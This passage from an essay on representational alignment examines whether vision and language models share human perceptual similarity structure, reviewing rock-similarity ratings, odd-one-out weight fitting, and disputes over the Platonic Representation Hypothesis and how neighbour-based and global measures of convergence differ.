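The structuralist needs either irregularities within the circles or relations to something else to tell the circles apart. Human colour space has many irregularities, which is why an algorithm could match GPT-4's colour ratings with people's without labels. A set of emotions is unlikely to have exactly the same irregularities. The problem of equal shapes is therefore worst for idealised circles and coarse two-dimensional maps, which most studies of language models report.

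Relations to a third domain would also help distinguish the two circles. In a language model, red is presumably close to "tomato" and "paint", while anger is close to "shout". Swapping the circles would change those distances unless the swap also moved these other words. With enough such relations, each circle would have its own place in the model's overall structure, and the structuralist wouldn't need to mention inputs or behaviour.

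I think this is a good reply, but it means a match in the hue plane is no longer sufficient. The dimensions that looked like surplus now help determine which quality the circle concerns, so two systems that differ in them may differ in more than irrelevant detail. Paßler and Doerig would discount the distances to tomatoes and paint if later processing didn't use them, while a structuralist who counts every distance would still include them.

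The reply also requires distances between domains. A language model always has them, but Fleming and Shea suspect that human quality spaces may not. If human colours have no distance to emotions or to any other domain, the structuralist can use relations between domains to identify the hue circle in the model but not in the person it is supposed to match.

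## Images of rocks and everyday objects in vision models

A hue circle needs only two dimensions, but similarity judgements about photographs need about eight for rocks and nearly 70 for everyday objects. People also give some of these dimensions far more weight than others. A vision model might represent every dimension that people use and still produce different similarities between pictures, because it weights the dimensions differently. When researchers adjust these weights, the match with people improves a great deal. It is less clear whether the resulting structure was already in the model or came from the adjustment.

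### Rating 360 rocks

In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) used 360 photographs of rocks, 12 from each of 30 geological categories. Earlier researchers had collected people's similarity ratings for these photographs and used MDS to build an eight-dimensional space from the ratings. Seven of the dimensions correspond to properties that people can rate directly, such as lightness, grain size and shininess, and the eighth seems to involve shape.

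Sanders and colleagues gave the photographs in pairs to vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. They asked each model to rate how similar the two rocks looked, on a scale from 1 to 9, for all 64,620 pairs. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, they averaged the 20 most likely answers, weighted by their probabilities. They also included two kinds of model that cannot give ratings: CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, and image classifiers such as ResNet-50. For these, they used the distance between a model's internal activations for the two photographs.

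They turned each table into an eight-dimensional space with a version of MDS that uses only the rank order of the ratings, so it didn't matter that GPT-4o tended to give lower ratings than people. They then used Procrustes alignment to rotate each model's space to fit the human one. Unlike the versions described earlier, theirs could also rescale each dimension separately. The table shows how well each model's coordinates correlated with the human ones across the 360 rocks.

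| Human dimension | GPT-4o, 8 dimensions | GPT-4o, 10 dimensions | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | CLIP | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightness | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Grain size | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Rough or smooth texture | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Shininess | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Organisation | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Chromaticity | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
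| Red-green hue | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Eighth (perhaps shape) | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Most of these correlations are high, even for the image classifier. The exception is red-green hue, which is nearly absent from the CLIP and ResNet spaces and weak in GPT-4o's unless that space has ten dimensions.

### GPT-4o's missing hue dimension

For the second column, Sanders and colleagues reran MDS on GPT-4o's ratings with ten dimensions and rotated the result onto the eight human dimensions. The correlation for hue rose from 0.32 to 0.80, so GPT-4o's space now accounts for about 64 per cent of the variation in human hue coordinates, up from about 10 per cent.

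Some of this gain could come from the extra freedom in fitting. Rotating one eight-dimensional space onto another takes 28 adjustable angles, while choosing eight perpendicular directions in a ten-dimensional space takes 44. The fit covers 2,880 numbers (360 rocks on eight dimensions), so the 16 extra angles can't improve it much by chance. If the two new dimensions were random, they would account for about 0.6 per cent of the variation in hue that the first fit had missed, which would raise the correlation from 0.32 to about 0.33.

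This estimate treats the rocks as independent, but rocks from the same category tend to look alike. In the worst case, all the variation would lie between the 30 categories, leaving in effect only 30 items to fit. Two random dimensions would then raise the correlation to about 0.41. Even ten random dimensions, all used to fit hue alone, would raise it only to about 0.59.

Chance probably explains only a small part of the gain for hue. It should also have improved the other dimensions that had room to improve, but texture and the eighth dimension each gained only 0.03, and the largest gain after hue was 0.08, for chromaticity. A control with random dimensions or a test on rocks left out of the fit would be better evidence than these estimates, but Sanders and colleagues don't report either.

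The ten-dimensional fit can also discard two directions, an advantage that would remain even with unlimited data. When both spaces have eight dimensions, each direction in GPT-4o's space has to match something in the human one. If GPT-4o's ratings depend on some feature that people ignore, that feature takes up space, and hue may be matched only to what remains after the other seven dimensions are matched. With ten dimensions, the rotation can drop the feature. The higher correlation therefore comes from a weaker comparison, in which the fit can ignore extra dimensions in GPT-4o's space.

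Sanders and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o does represent hue but spreads the information across additional dimensions. However, the axes of an MDS map are arbitrary, because rotating the map leaves all its distances unchanged. A pattern that runs across several axes can always be rotated to line up with one of them, and the rotation doesn't change how much a difference in hue adds to the distance between two rocks. The simplest explanation is that hue influenced GPT-4o's ratings too little to appear in a map with eight dimensions, but enough to appear in one with ten.

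A correlation doesn't show how small that influence is. Shrinking the red-green axis of the four hues to a tenth of its length puts red at (0.1, 0) and green at (−0.1, 0). Both axes still correlate perfectly with the human ones, but red and green are now only 0.2 apart, while yellow and blue are still 2 apart. The result is much like the flattened circle that colour-blind people produced when they judged colours they could see. So GPT-4o's ratings could contain a recognisable hue dimension, with a correlation of 0.80, even if it rated a reddish rock and a greenish one as nearly the same.

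Hue can be prominent enough to appear in only eight dimensions, as it did for Qwen with a correlation of 0.75. Sanders and colleagues tried ten dimensions only for GPT-4o, so CLIP and ResNet-50 may also contain information about hue that an eight-dimensional map leaves out.

### Predicting how people classify rocks

Sanders and colleagues also tested whether the models' spaces could predict what people do. In an earlier experiment, people had learned to sort 120 of the rocks into ten categories. To predict their answers, Sanders and colleagues used a standard psychological model in which a person compares a new rock with remembered examples of each category. Leaving aside occasional guesses, the probability of putting rock *i* in category *J* is proportional to

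( Σ e^(−c·d(i, j)) )^γ,

where the sum runs over the examples *j* in that category, and *c* and γ are fitted constants. The exponential is Shepard's law again. The basic version has three adjustable numbers, counting the guessing rate, to fit 1,200 proportions. An extended version adds five more rated properties of the rocks and lets every dimension have its own weight, which makes 16 adjustable numbers.

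| Source of the eight-dimensional space | Variance explained, basic version | Variance explained, extended version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.5 per cent | 92.8 per cent |
| Llama 4 Scout | 86.0 per cent | 91.8 per cent |
| People's similarity ratings | 83.5 per cent | 92.1 per cent |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 75.7 per cent | 89.4 per cent |
| CLIP | 72.9 per cent | 89.0 per cent |
| ResNet-50 | 55.0 per cent | 84.0 per cent |

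GPT-4o's space predicted people's classifications better than the space built from people's own ratings. Sanders and colleagues think this is because the human ratings are noisy, with only one or two for most pairs, whereas GPT-4o's ratings may capture the same structure more cleanly. That is plausible, but a precise measurement of a slightly different space can also predict better than a rough measurement of the right one. For example, GPT-4o may draw on geological information and rate two pieces of granite as more alike because both are granite. People who had just learned the categories would also tend to classify rocks by rock type.

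On average, Qwen's space matched the human dimensions slightly better than GPT-4o's, mainly because of hue, but it was much worse at predicting classification. Correlations for separate dimensions don't reflect how much weight each one has, while the basic version of the classification model uses the distances unchanged. When each dimension could be weighted separately, the gap between the best and worst spaces shrank from 34.5 percentage points to 8.8, though the five added properties must also have helped.

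### Fitting weights to odd-one-out choices

For everyday objects, researchers have fitted the weights directly to human judgements. The data come from THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. People saw three photographs at a time and picked the odd one out, which implies that the other two looked more alike. The choice is easy for a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but people disagree about a knife, a table and a candelabra. Because of such disagreements, no model could predict more than about 67 per cent of the choices, compared with a third by guessing.

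Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, tested many vision models on these choices. They first used each model's unmodified activations and counted the least similar image as its odd one out. The training data and training objective affected the results much more than a model's size or accuracy, neither of which consistently improved them.

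They then fitted a matrix W that transforms the activations. If x_i is the activation vector for image *i*, the similarity of two images after the transformation is

S_ij = (W x_i) · (W x_j),

and the predicted probability that people will pair *i* with *j* and leave out *k* is

e^(S_ij) / ( e^(S_ij) + e^(S_ik) + e^(S_jk) ).

The fit looks for the W that makes people's actual choices most probable, with a penalty for large entries.

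Suppose, for example, that a network has one dimension for whether a thing is an animal and another for how green it is. A lizard is at (1, 2), a leaf at (0, 2) and a dog at (1, 0). The similarity of lizard and leaf is 4, that of lizard and dog is 1, and that of dog and leaf is 0, so the formula gives a 94 per cent chance that the dog is the odd one out. If W doubles the animal dimension and halves the green one, the lizard moves to (2, 1), the leaf to (0, 1) and the dog to (2, 0). The lizard's similarity to the leaf falls to 1 and its similarity to the dog rises to 4. The lizard now most resembles the dog, and the leaf is the odd one out with the same 94 per cent probability, even though W has added no information about lizards.

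Any W is equivalent to a rotation, a stretch or shrinkage along each of the new axes, and a second rotation that doesn't affect similarities. Fitting W is therefore a search for a projection match, as with a linear probe, and in 768 dimensions W has 589,824 adjustable entries. Similar freedom made success nearly automatic with the 18 colour words, so Muttenthaler and colleagues tested the fit on objects left out of it.

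The best models reached between 60 and 61.5 per cent on these new objects. The fitted weights also improved the match with two other sets of human judgements, from people arranging pictures on a screen. Random vectors would have failed on both the new objects and these other judgements.

### What the fit does to nearby images

In *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) then investigated how such a fit affects the rest of the representation. They used 4.7 million odd-one-out choices from 12,340 people and compared the kind of fit described above, which they call naive, with their own method, gLocal. The table gives their results for one version of CLIP.

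| Test | Original | Naive fit | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd-one-out choices for new objects | 46.7 per cent | 60.1 per cent | 60.1 per cent |
| Correlation with King and colleagues' similarity data | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Correlation with Cichy and colleagues' similarity data | 0.36 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Correlation with Peterson and colleagues' similarity data | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Learning new image categories from a few examples | 67.7 per cent | 47.6 per cent | 69.9 per cent |

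CLIP was originally about 40 per cent of the way from guessing to the 67 per cent limit, and either fit took it to about 79 per cent of the way. But the naive fit made CLIP much worse at learning new categories from five examples of each. It also disrupted the fine structure of the space. Muttenthaler and colleagues found the closest neighbour of each of 50,000 photographs among the rest, and only 12.2 per cent still had the same one after the naive fit.

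The data and the penalty together cause this damage. The three photographs in each trial showed randomly chosen objects, so people could usually decide by broad category, and their choices contain little information about how one terrier differs from another. The penalty on large entries pulls every weight towards zero unless it helps predict the human choices. A dimension that separates breeds of dog therefore shrinks, and a terrier's nearest neighbour may become a poodle.

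The gLocal method changes what happens to the dimensions that the choices don't need. It minimises

(1 − α) × (misfit with human choices) + α × (change in local similarities) + λ × ‖W − cI‖²,

where α and λ set the balance, I is the matrix that leaves everything unchanged, and c is the average of W's diagonal entries. The last term pulls W towards a uniform rescaling instead of towards zero, so an unneeded dimension keeps roughly its old weight. The middle term compares each image's similarities to all the others before and after the transformation, and can give most weight to its closest neighbours. With both terms, 76.3 per cent of photographs kept their closest neighbour. The last term did most of the work, since a version without the middle one preserved 73.7 per cent.

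Muttenthaler and colleagues used CKA to compare the gLocal space with the naive fit and the original CLIP space. It resembled the naive fit in the ten components with the most variance, but was closer to the original CLIP space in the remaining 758. Its broad arrangement of animals, food and tools therefore follows human judgements, while the fine distinctions within those groups still come largely from CLIP.

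The table also shows that human choices don't come close to determining the weights. The naive and gLocal fits predict people's choices about equally well, but they give different closest matches for most photographs. If we say that human similarity structure is in CLIP because some set of weights brings it out, we have to add that very different sets do so about as well.

As a control, Muttenthaler and colleagues replaced every human choice with a different object from the same three. Fitting to these false choices either left the space unchanged or made the model considerably worse at other tasks, so the improvement in learning depends on the choices being human. But we would need the accuracy on false choices for new objects to know how easily CLIP's features could fit an inhuman structure.

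### Training human structure into a network

In these experiments the network stays the same and the weights are applied afterwards. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, changed the network. They began with a large vision model and fitted a transformation to the THINGS choices, which brought it to 61.7 per cent. They then used this model to label many new triplets of photographs, and trained other vision models to give similar answers using their own activations.

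They tested these models on new human judgements at several levels of detail. When the three photographs came from broadly different categories, the original models agreed with people's majority choice between 36.1 and 57.4 per cent of the time, and the lower figure is barely better than guessing. After training, the models agreed with the majority between 65.7 and 68.6 per cent of the time. Individual people agreed with one another 61.9 per cent of the time, but a model can exceed that figure because it only has to predict the majority choice.

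The gains were smaller for photographs from within one category. Most of the original models scored between 46.0 and 57.7 per cent, and those given the extra training scored between 58.9 and 62.9. DINOv1 scored 62.9 without the extra training. Muttenthaler and colleagues conclude that ordinary training captures similarity among closely related things better than relations between broad categories. In one standard classifier, for example, lizards were close to some plants and fruits because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds. After the extra training, they were closer to other animals.

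The trained models also became less certain in the cases where people took longer to answer. For broad categories, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5. Some of this rise may come from the teacher, because the training used its graded judgements and not just its first choices. Still, nobody trained the models on response times, so the result suggests that they had learned more than which answers were correct.

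### The dimensions that networks and people share

A fit to human choices can find human dimensions in a network, but it doesn't show which dimensions the network would use without that fit. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) treated a network like another participant. They took VGG-16, an image classifier that neuroscientists often use, and used its unmodified activations to work out which image it would pick as the odd one out in each of 20 million triplets. They then looked for a small set of dimensions that would explain the network's choices and, separately but with the same method, a small set that would explain 4.7 million human choices.

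The network's representation had 70 dimensions and the human one had 68, but the dimensions differed in content. Raters judged most of the human dimensions to be semantic, meaning they concerned what kind of thing an object is, such as food or technology. Many of the network's dimensions were visual, such as roundness or greenness, or mixed visual and semantic content. Four other networks showed the same visual bias.

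When Mahner and colleagues compared the network's dimensions directly with human ones, the network's only approximated them. A dimension that seems to stand for animals may include some non-animals and leave out some animals. Many of the network's dimensions still looked familiar, and experiments on the images seemed to confirm their labels. For instance, pictures generated to maximise a dimension had the labelled property.

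A network's similarity judgements may differ from people's for at least two reasons: it may weight the same dimensions differently, or the dimensions themselves may differ. Reweighting can correct only the first problem. That would help explain why the linear fits improved so much on the original activations but stopped at about 61 per cent, when a model built from human choices alone reaches about 64. The 2022 study found a similar pattern for individual concepts. Dimensions for animals and food were easy to recover from the networks, while those for sports and royal objects were harder, especially in models with less varied training data.

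The visual bias also raises doubt about whether the human judgements reflect visual experience. People who pick the leaf as the odd one out because lizards and dogs are both animals may be relying on what they know about lizards rather than how lizards look. Fleming and Shea left open whether similarity judgements about such items reflect experience at all. A network that relies on appearance could match human knowledge poorly and still be fairly close to human visual experience. This doubt applies less to the rock study, because its prompt asked how similar the rocks looked.

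### Whether a fitted structure belongs to the model

*Getting aligned on representational alignment*, a 2023 survey, describes the odd-one-out fit as a transformation from the network's space into the human one. On that description, the human structure is in the space the transformation maps to, and the network's space is only the starting point. Whether the network also had that structure before the fit depends on what we think the weights contribute.

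The best evidence that the structure belongs to the model is that the weights in W work for objects they were not fitted to. W contains no entry for lizards, so it can place a new photograph of a lizard near the dogs only because the network already responds to something that lizards and dogs have in common. W also cannot separate two images that produce the same activations. Muttenthaler and colleagues likewise conclude from their 2023 results that image-caption models seem to have a "pre-existing representation" of the concepts that organise human judgements. Their method did not consistently help models trained only on the standard ImageNet photographs, and they suspect that these models lack some of the concepts. These failures would be hard to explain if W could produce human structure from any model's activations.

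People's weights also vary. The extended model of rock classification gives each dimension a weight because learners pay more attention to the properties that distinguish the categories. Zhao, Lin and Zhu (2026), in *Multidimensional Observer Model and Perceptual Dimensions of Human Image Quality Assessment*, fitted projections of network features to people's choices between distorted images. About ten dimensions were enough for blur and similar distortions, but comparisons that depended on an image's content needed roughly ten times as many. They infer that people construct different perceptual spaces for different tasks. Someone can pair the lizard with the leaf when attending to colour and with the dog when attending to kind, so it seems too strict to say that a network lacks human structure because its default weights differ from ours.

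The opposite view is that a quality space consists of precisely such weights. The lizard was closer to the leaf before the fit and closer to the dog after it. For a structuralist, such facts about relative similarity are the structure, and here they came from millions of human choices. The success on new objects shows only that the network has enough information for someone to construct human similarities from it. A digital camera has this kind of information too. Its sensor responds to light differently from our cones, but a technician can fit a small matrix that converts its readings into approximate cone signals. The matrix will work even for scenes the camera has never recorded, but few people would conclude that the sensor had our colour structure all along.

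A single network can also yield many different structures. Chong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Visual Brain Encoding Models with Individual Perceptual Similarity Judgments*, started with DreamSim, a vision model already tuned to average human judgements. Without changing the model, they fitted a separate set of 1,792 weights to each of eight people, who had arranged the same 100 pictures by similarity. They then tuned models of each person's brain activity to the personal versions. These brain models matched the person's judgements better overall than ones tuned to the average version, and reflected how the eight people's judgements resembled or differed from one another. All eight similarity structures came from the same activations. If a network had every structure that can be recovered from it, DreamSim would have all eight at once, as well as countless others that match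 no person's judgements.

Both sides are partly right, because a linear fit takes the distinctions between images from the network and the weight of each distinction from the human data. A fit to human choices is therefore good evidence that a network shares some of the dimensions people use, but it is evidence that the network shares their similarities only if something in the network applies similar weights. Paßler and Doerig's exploitation criterion implies the same distinction. The corrected space is part of how the camera works if the camera's own software applies the matrix and uses the result to sort its pictures, but not if a technician applies the matrix later on another computer.

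The naive fit suggests that CLIP does not use such weights. Learning new categories from a few examples depends on distinctions that the fit almost erases, so those surrounding dimensions are useful to the network even though people's odd-one-out choices hardly reflect them. This objection does not apply to the gLocal weights, which improve learning, but the improvement shows only that CLIP would benefit from using them.

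GPT-4o's rock ratings are different because its own processing determined how much lightness, grain and hue counted. Researchers chose the number of dimensions and the rotation, but not the ratings. The low weight on hue and the close agreement with people about lightness and shininess are therefore facts about GPT-4o, at least when it compares rocks. Rotating ten dimensions onto eight showed that the model represented hue, but disregarded how little hue had counted.

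Researchers can also look for dimensions without using human data as a target. In *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) split a table of similarities into a few dimensions with no negative values, and choose the number of dimensions by testing how well they predict entries left out of the fit. In simulations, this method detected dimensions that RSA on the whole table usually missed because they contributed so little variance. If it found a red-green dimension in GPT-4o's ratings of rocks, that dimension could not be the result of rotating the dimensions towards human data. The method would also give some idea of how much hue contributed to the ratings. Researchers still choose to exclude negative values, but that choice does not favour human structure in particular.

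The models in the 2025 study have human-like weights of their own, because training built them into the network. The weights came from people through a teacher model, but the models still have them, just as someone who learns from an expert to tell wines apart has that ability. The two views disagree about what the training did. If distances between activations are what matter, moving the lizards away from the fruit helped give the models a similarity structure they had lacked, and would also have changed any experiences that depended on that structure. On the other view, it is enough that some choice of weights recovers the human structure, so the models had that structure before the training, which did not affect it.

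## Convergence between models, measured by neighbours and by whole geometry

Comparing a network's representation with people's requires deciding which distances must match, as well as which of the network's dimensions count. The colours that are close together for people might also be close together in the network, while the rest of the space is arranged differently. Researchers who compare models with each other face the same choice. Since 2024 they have argued over whether large models are coming to represent the world in the same way, and much of the disagreement arises because they measure different parts of the geometry.

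### Cutting the hue circle open

Neighbour overlap takes each item's *k* nearest neighbours in one representation and counts how many are also among its *k* nearest neighbours in the other:

overlap = average over all items of (number of shared neighbours / k).

The score is 1 when every item has the same neighbours in both representations. It averages k/(n − 1) for *n* items in two unrelated representations. Brouwer and Heeger's progression score for V4 measured neighbour overlap with two neighbours per colour.

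Suppose twelve hues, numbered 1 to 12, are evenly spaced round a circle, and the distance between two hues is the fewest steps between them. If we cut the circle between hues 12 and 1 and straighten it into a line, hues 2 to 11 keep both their nearest neighbours. Hues 1 and 12 each keep one and lose the other, because hue 3 replaces hue 12 as a neighbour of hue 1, and hue 10 replaces hue 1 as a neighbour of hue 12. The overlap, meaning the average share of nearest neighbours kept, is therefore (10 + ½ + ½)/12 = 11/12, or about 0.92.

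The correlation between the two sets of 66 distances is only about 0.53. Hues 1 and 12, which were one step apart, are now eleven steps apart, further than any other pair. With 120 hues from the same circle, the cut gives an overlap of 0.99 and a correlation of 0.60, so a finer sample makes the cut even harder to detect from neighbours.

Something like this could easily happen in practice. A system that arranged lights by wavelength would put red and violet, the two ends of the spectrum, furthest apart, although people see them as fairly close. The arc that language models produce for musical pitch has a similar fault, because it separates notes that are an octave apart, which people hear as similar.

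### The Platonic hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Minyoung Huh and colleagues propose that networks trained on different kinds of data converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. On this hypothesis, pictures and sentences are both shadows of the same events, and a good enough model of either will recover the reality behind them.

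They give a mathematical argument for an idealised world. Some training methods push a model towards representations in which, for any two items *a* and *b*,

⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ] + c.

The left side is the inner product of the two representations. The logarithm measures how much more often the items occur together than they would by chance, and *c* is a constant. If every event has exactly one picture and one caption, two pictures occur together as often as their captions do. A vision model and a language model would then have the same inner products, apart from the constant. The constant cancels when we calculate distances, so every distance would match, and the two models' representations of these items would be isomorphic.

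Their experiments tested for something weaker. They gave vision models 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and language models the captions, then calculated the neighbour overlap with *k* = 10. For each pair of models, they used the best score from any pair of layers. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16, so on average fewer than two of the ten neighbours matched. Unrelated representations would score about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 is noise or real disagreement.

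They had first tried centred kernel alignment (CKA), which showed only a very weak trend, even between models trained on the same kind of data. They judged it too strict for their purposes, since the exact similarity between an orange and Bill Gates may not matter. That is reasonable for such a mixed set of pictures, and if human quality spaces are separate, some of these distances may have no counterpart in experience. But red and green belong to the same domain, so it is much less clear that we can ignore the distance between them.

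### Scores that rise with a model's size

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons why larger models may appear to agree more when they don't.

One is width, the number of dimensions in a layer. Suppose two representations of the same *n* items consist of unrelated random numbers, with *d* dimensions each and equal spread in every direction. Their linear CKA averages roughly d/(n + d) rather than zero. With 1,024 items, that is 0.5 for 1,024 dimensions and 0.89 for 8,192. CKA gives these high values because its similarity tables include each item's similarity to itself. With enough dimensions, random items hardly resemble one another, so both tables have large entries on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, which makes the tables similar. Real representations vary much more in some directions than in others, which reduces the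 effect. Neighbour overlap hardly has this problem, since its chance level depends on *k* and *n* but not on width.

The other reason is that deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, and so more chances to produce a high score. A language model with 32 layers and a vision model with 24 give 768 pairs. If the scores varied independently by chance, the highest of 768 would be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average. The real effect is smaller because neighbouring layers are similar.

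To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to the right pictures, recalculate the score for every pair of layers, and take the highest. Repeating this many times shows how high the best score can get without any real correspondence. They set a threshold *t* that about 95 per cent of these scores don't exceed, and convert the observed score *s* to

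(s − t) / (1 − t),

or to zero if *s* is below *t*. For example, a CKA of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2, while a neighbour overlap of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.02 becomes 0.14.

They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 Wikipedia items. It lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For a score based on Procrustes alignment, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For neighbour overlap, it stayed near 0.85.

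Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which items are near each other. They found no agreement between models on the distances themselves, even among close neighbours. Two models related like the hue circle and the cut line would satisfy this hypothesis fairly well.

The result mainly concerns whether global agreement between models grows with their capability. Even if it doesn't clearly grow, the models may still have some global agreement that stays about the same. Gröger and colleagues therefore say they are refining the Platonic hypothesis, not refuting it.

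### Global structure without exact distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison changes two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and uses distances only to decide which items are neighbours, whereas CKA is global and depends on the numerical similarities. Either contrast could explain why the two measures give different results.

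To separate the two, they needed a global measure that also ignores exact distances. They used the minimum spanning tree, which links all the items with the smallest possible total length and no loops. For *n* items it has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of links that two representations have in common. If the items form two widely separated clusters, each item's nearest neighbours may all lie within its own cluster, but the tree must include a link across the gap.

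This test covered the same 204 model pairs, with the same kind of correction. Every pair shared more of the tree than chance would explain, and larger models generally shared more. The tree scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 with neighbour overlap. So the similarity in which items are linked extends beyond separate neighbourhoods.

They then made both measures take account of distance. They divided the distances in each model by that model's 90th percentile and gave each shared link or neighbour a credit of

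(shorter distance / longer distance)^(1/τ),

where a smaller value of τ demands closer agreement. In the table, "kept" means the average score as a share of the score without any distance requirement. The last two columns give the average rank correlation between a language model's size and its score, within families of models.

| τ | Credit when distances differ by 10 per cent | Neighbour score kept | Tree score kept | Size correlation, neighbours | Size correlation, tree |
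|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances ignored | 1 | 100 per cent | 100 per cent | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6 per cent | 83.0 per cent | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2 per cent | 34.9 per cent | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8 per cent | 5.5 per cent | 0.27 | 0.35 |

Local and global scores fall together as the test becomes stricter. A stricter test has to lower the scores, but it does not have to lower their correlations with size, so the decline in those correlations is better evidence that models converge less on distances than on relations. The local and global scores diverge mainly at the strictest setting, τ = 0.0001, where 183 pairs still match on neighbours better than chance but only 82 match on the tree.

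However, the strict settings lower the score even for fairly small differences in distance. The neighbour score kept at τ = 0.1 is about what we would expect if every shared neighbour's distance differed by 10 per cent between the two models. That is a fairly small discrepancy, although distances in high-dimensional spaces tend to be similar anyway, which may explain some of the agreement. The low scores further down the table show that the distances aren't nearly identical, but not that the distances are very different.

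The tree also misses a kind of global structure that matters for hue, the closed circle. Because a tree can't contain a loop, it has to leave out one of the circle's twelve equally short links. If it leaves out the link between hues 12 and 1, it matches the cut line perfectly. Otherwise, ten of its eleven links match. The score is therefore at least 0.91, so comparing trees doesn't distinguish a closed circle from a line. Requiring the distances to match would reveal the cut only indirectly, because the shared links keep their length but the 90th percentile of pairwise distances rises from 5 steps to 8. You et al. say that their tree doesn't capture the full global geometry and that other global structures might converge differently.

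*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) provides some evidence of broader agreement between models. For each word, the researchers found the direction in a layer's activations that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. Across vision and language models, these directions mostly matched after a single rotation, fitted on a subset of the words. A rotation preserves every distance, so an exact match would mean that the directions had the same overall geometry. The researchers also took a word's direction from a text-only model, rotated it and added it to the representation of one image region in a model that handles both images and text. This changed the second model's answer about which object was there.

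That experiment is relevant to Paßler and Doerig's requirement that later processing use a structure, because these directions are defined by their effect on the output. But they represent words a model might produce, rather than the items in its input. The directions could match between two models even if the models' activations for a set of colours were arranged differently.

### How near a nearest neighbour is

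Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, question whether the original measure was local, since ten neighbours out of 1,024 make up about 1 per cent of the set. In a small and varied collection, the nearest picture to a photograph of a car may be the only other car. Two models can then agree because the collection contains no other close match.

When the researchers searched for neighbours among 15 million items, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. For a car, the vision model's nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose, while the language model's might be a caption about the same make of car. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections, so the fall wasn't just an effect of having more items. When *k* was kept at 1 per cent of the collection,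 the agreement between vision and language stayed about the same as the collection grew.

Koepke and colleagues conclude that the local agreement Gröger and colleagues found and the global agreement that seemed to vanish both reflect the same coarse overlap. Their results for the ImageNet photographs support this. With detailed captions, the similarity between vision and language models was only 51 to 58 per cent of that between vision models when measured by representational similarity analysis (RSA), but 83 to 92 per cent when measured by CKA, which depends more on the directions with the most variance.

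They also cut both representations down to their strongest directions. The RSA score between vision and language was 0.75 with three directions and fell to 0.55 as they added the rest. The added directions contained more than noise, because including them kept bringing each reduced representation closer to the model's own full one. This is the pattern of a projection match, in which each model uses the surrounding dimensions differently.

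Two geometries can easily be similar overall but differ in which items are neighbours. Take 120 hues on a circle and swap the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on. Each hue keeps only one of its two neighbours, so the neighbour overlap falls to 0.5, but the correlation between the original and new distances across all pairs is still about 0.997. Gröger and colleagues note that if two geometries match completely, their neighbourhoods must match too. Even a very close approximate match doesn't guarantee this.

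Researchers also disagree about whether the original trend continues. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that recent ones do not fit the trend when reasoning and knowledge tests measure their ability. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that the trend continues for newer models if the captions are clean and informative enough. Both studies find that a vision model and a language model agree much less than two models of the same kind.

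### When neighbours would be enough for experience

The case for a neighbour criterion is strongest if experience depends on discrimination, as it does in perceptual reality monitoring theory. A just-noticeable difference is the smallest difference a person can reliably detect. If the perceived difference between two hues is the number of just-noticeable steps on the shortest route between them, a complete list of which pairs of hues are one step apart would determine every distance, including the distance between opposite hues.

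Even then, an overlap of 0.92 would not be enough. If each of the twelve hues is one just-noticeable step from the next, the circle has twelve such steps. Cutting the circle removes one step but changes 15 of the 66 distances between pairs of hues. The missing step only slightly lowers an average over neighbours, although the whole shape depends on it. The neighbours would have to match everywhere, or at least wherever a mismatch would affect the routes between other hues.

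Knowing which items are nearest neighbours is also not enough to recover just-noticeable differences. An item always has ten nearest neighbours, however far away they are, whereas a just-noticeable difference is a fixed amount of perceived difference. A researcher would need to know how far away the neighbours are, and Gröger and colleagues found no agreement between models on those distances. The Wikipedia pictures don't test fine discrimination either, since most people could tell any two of them apart at a glance.

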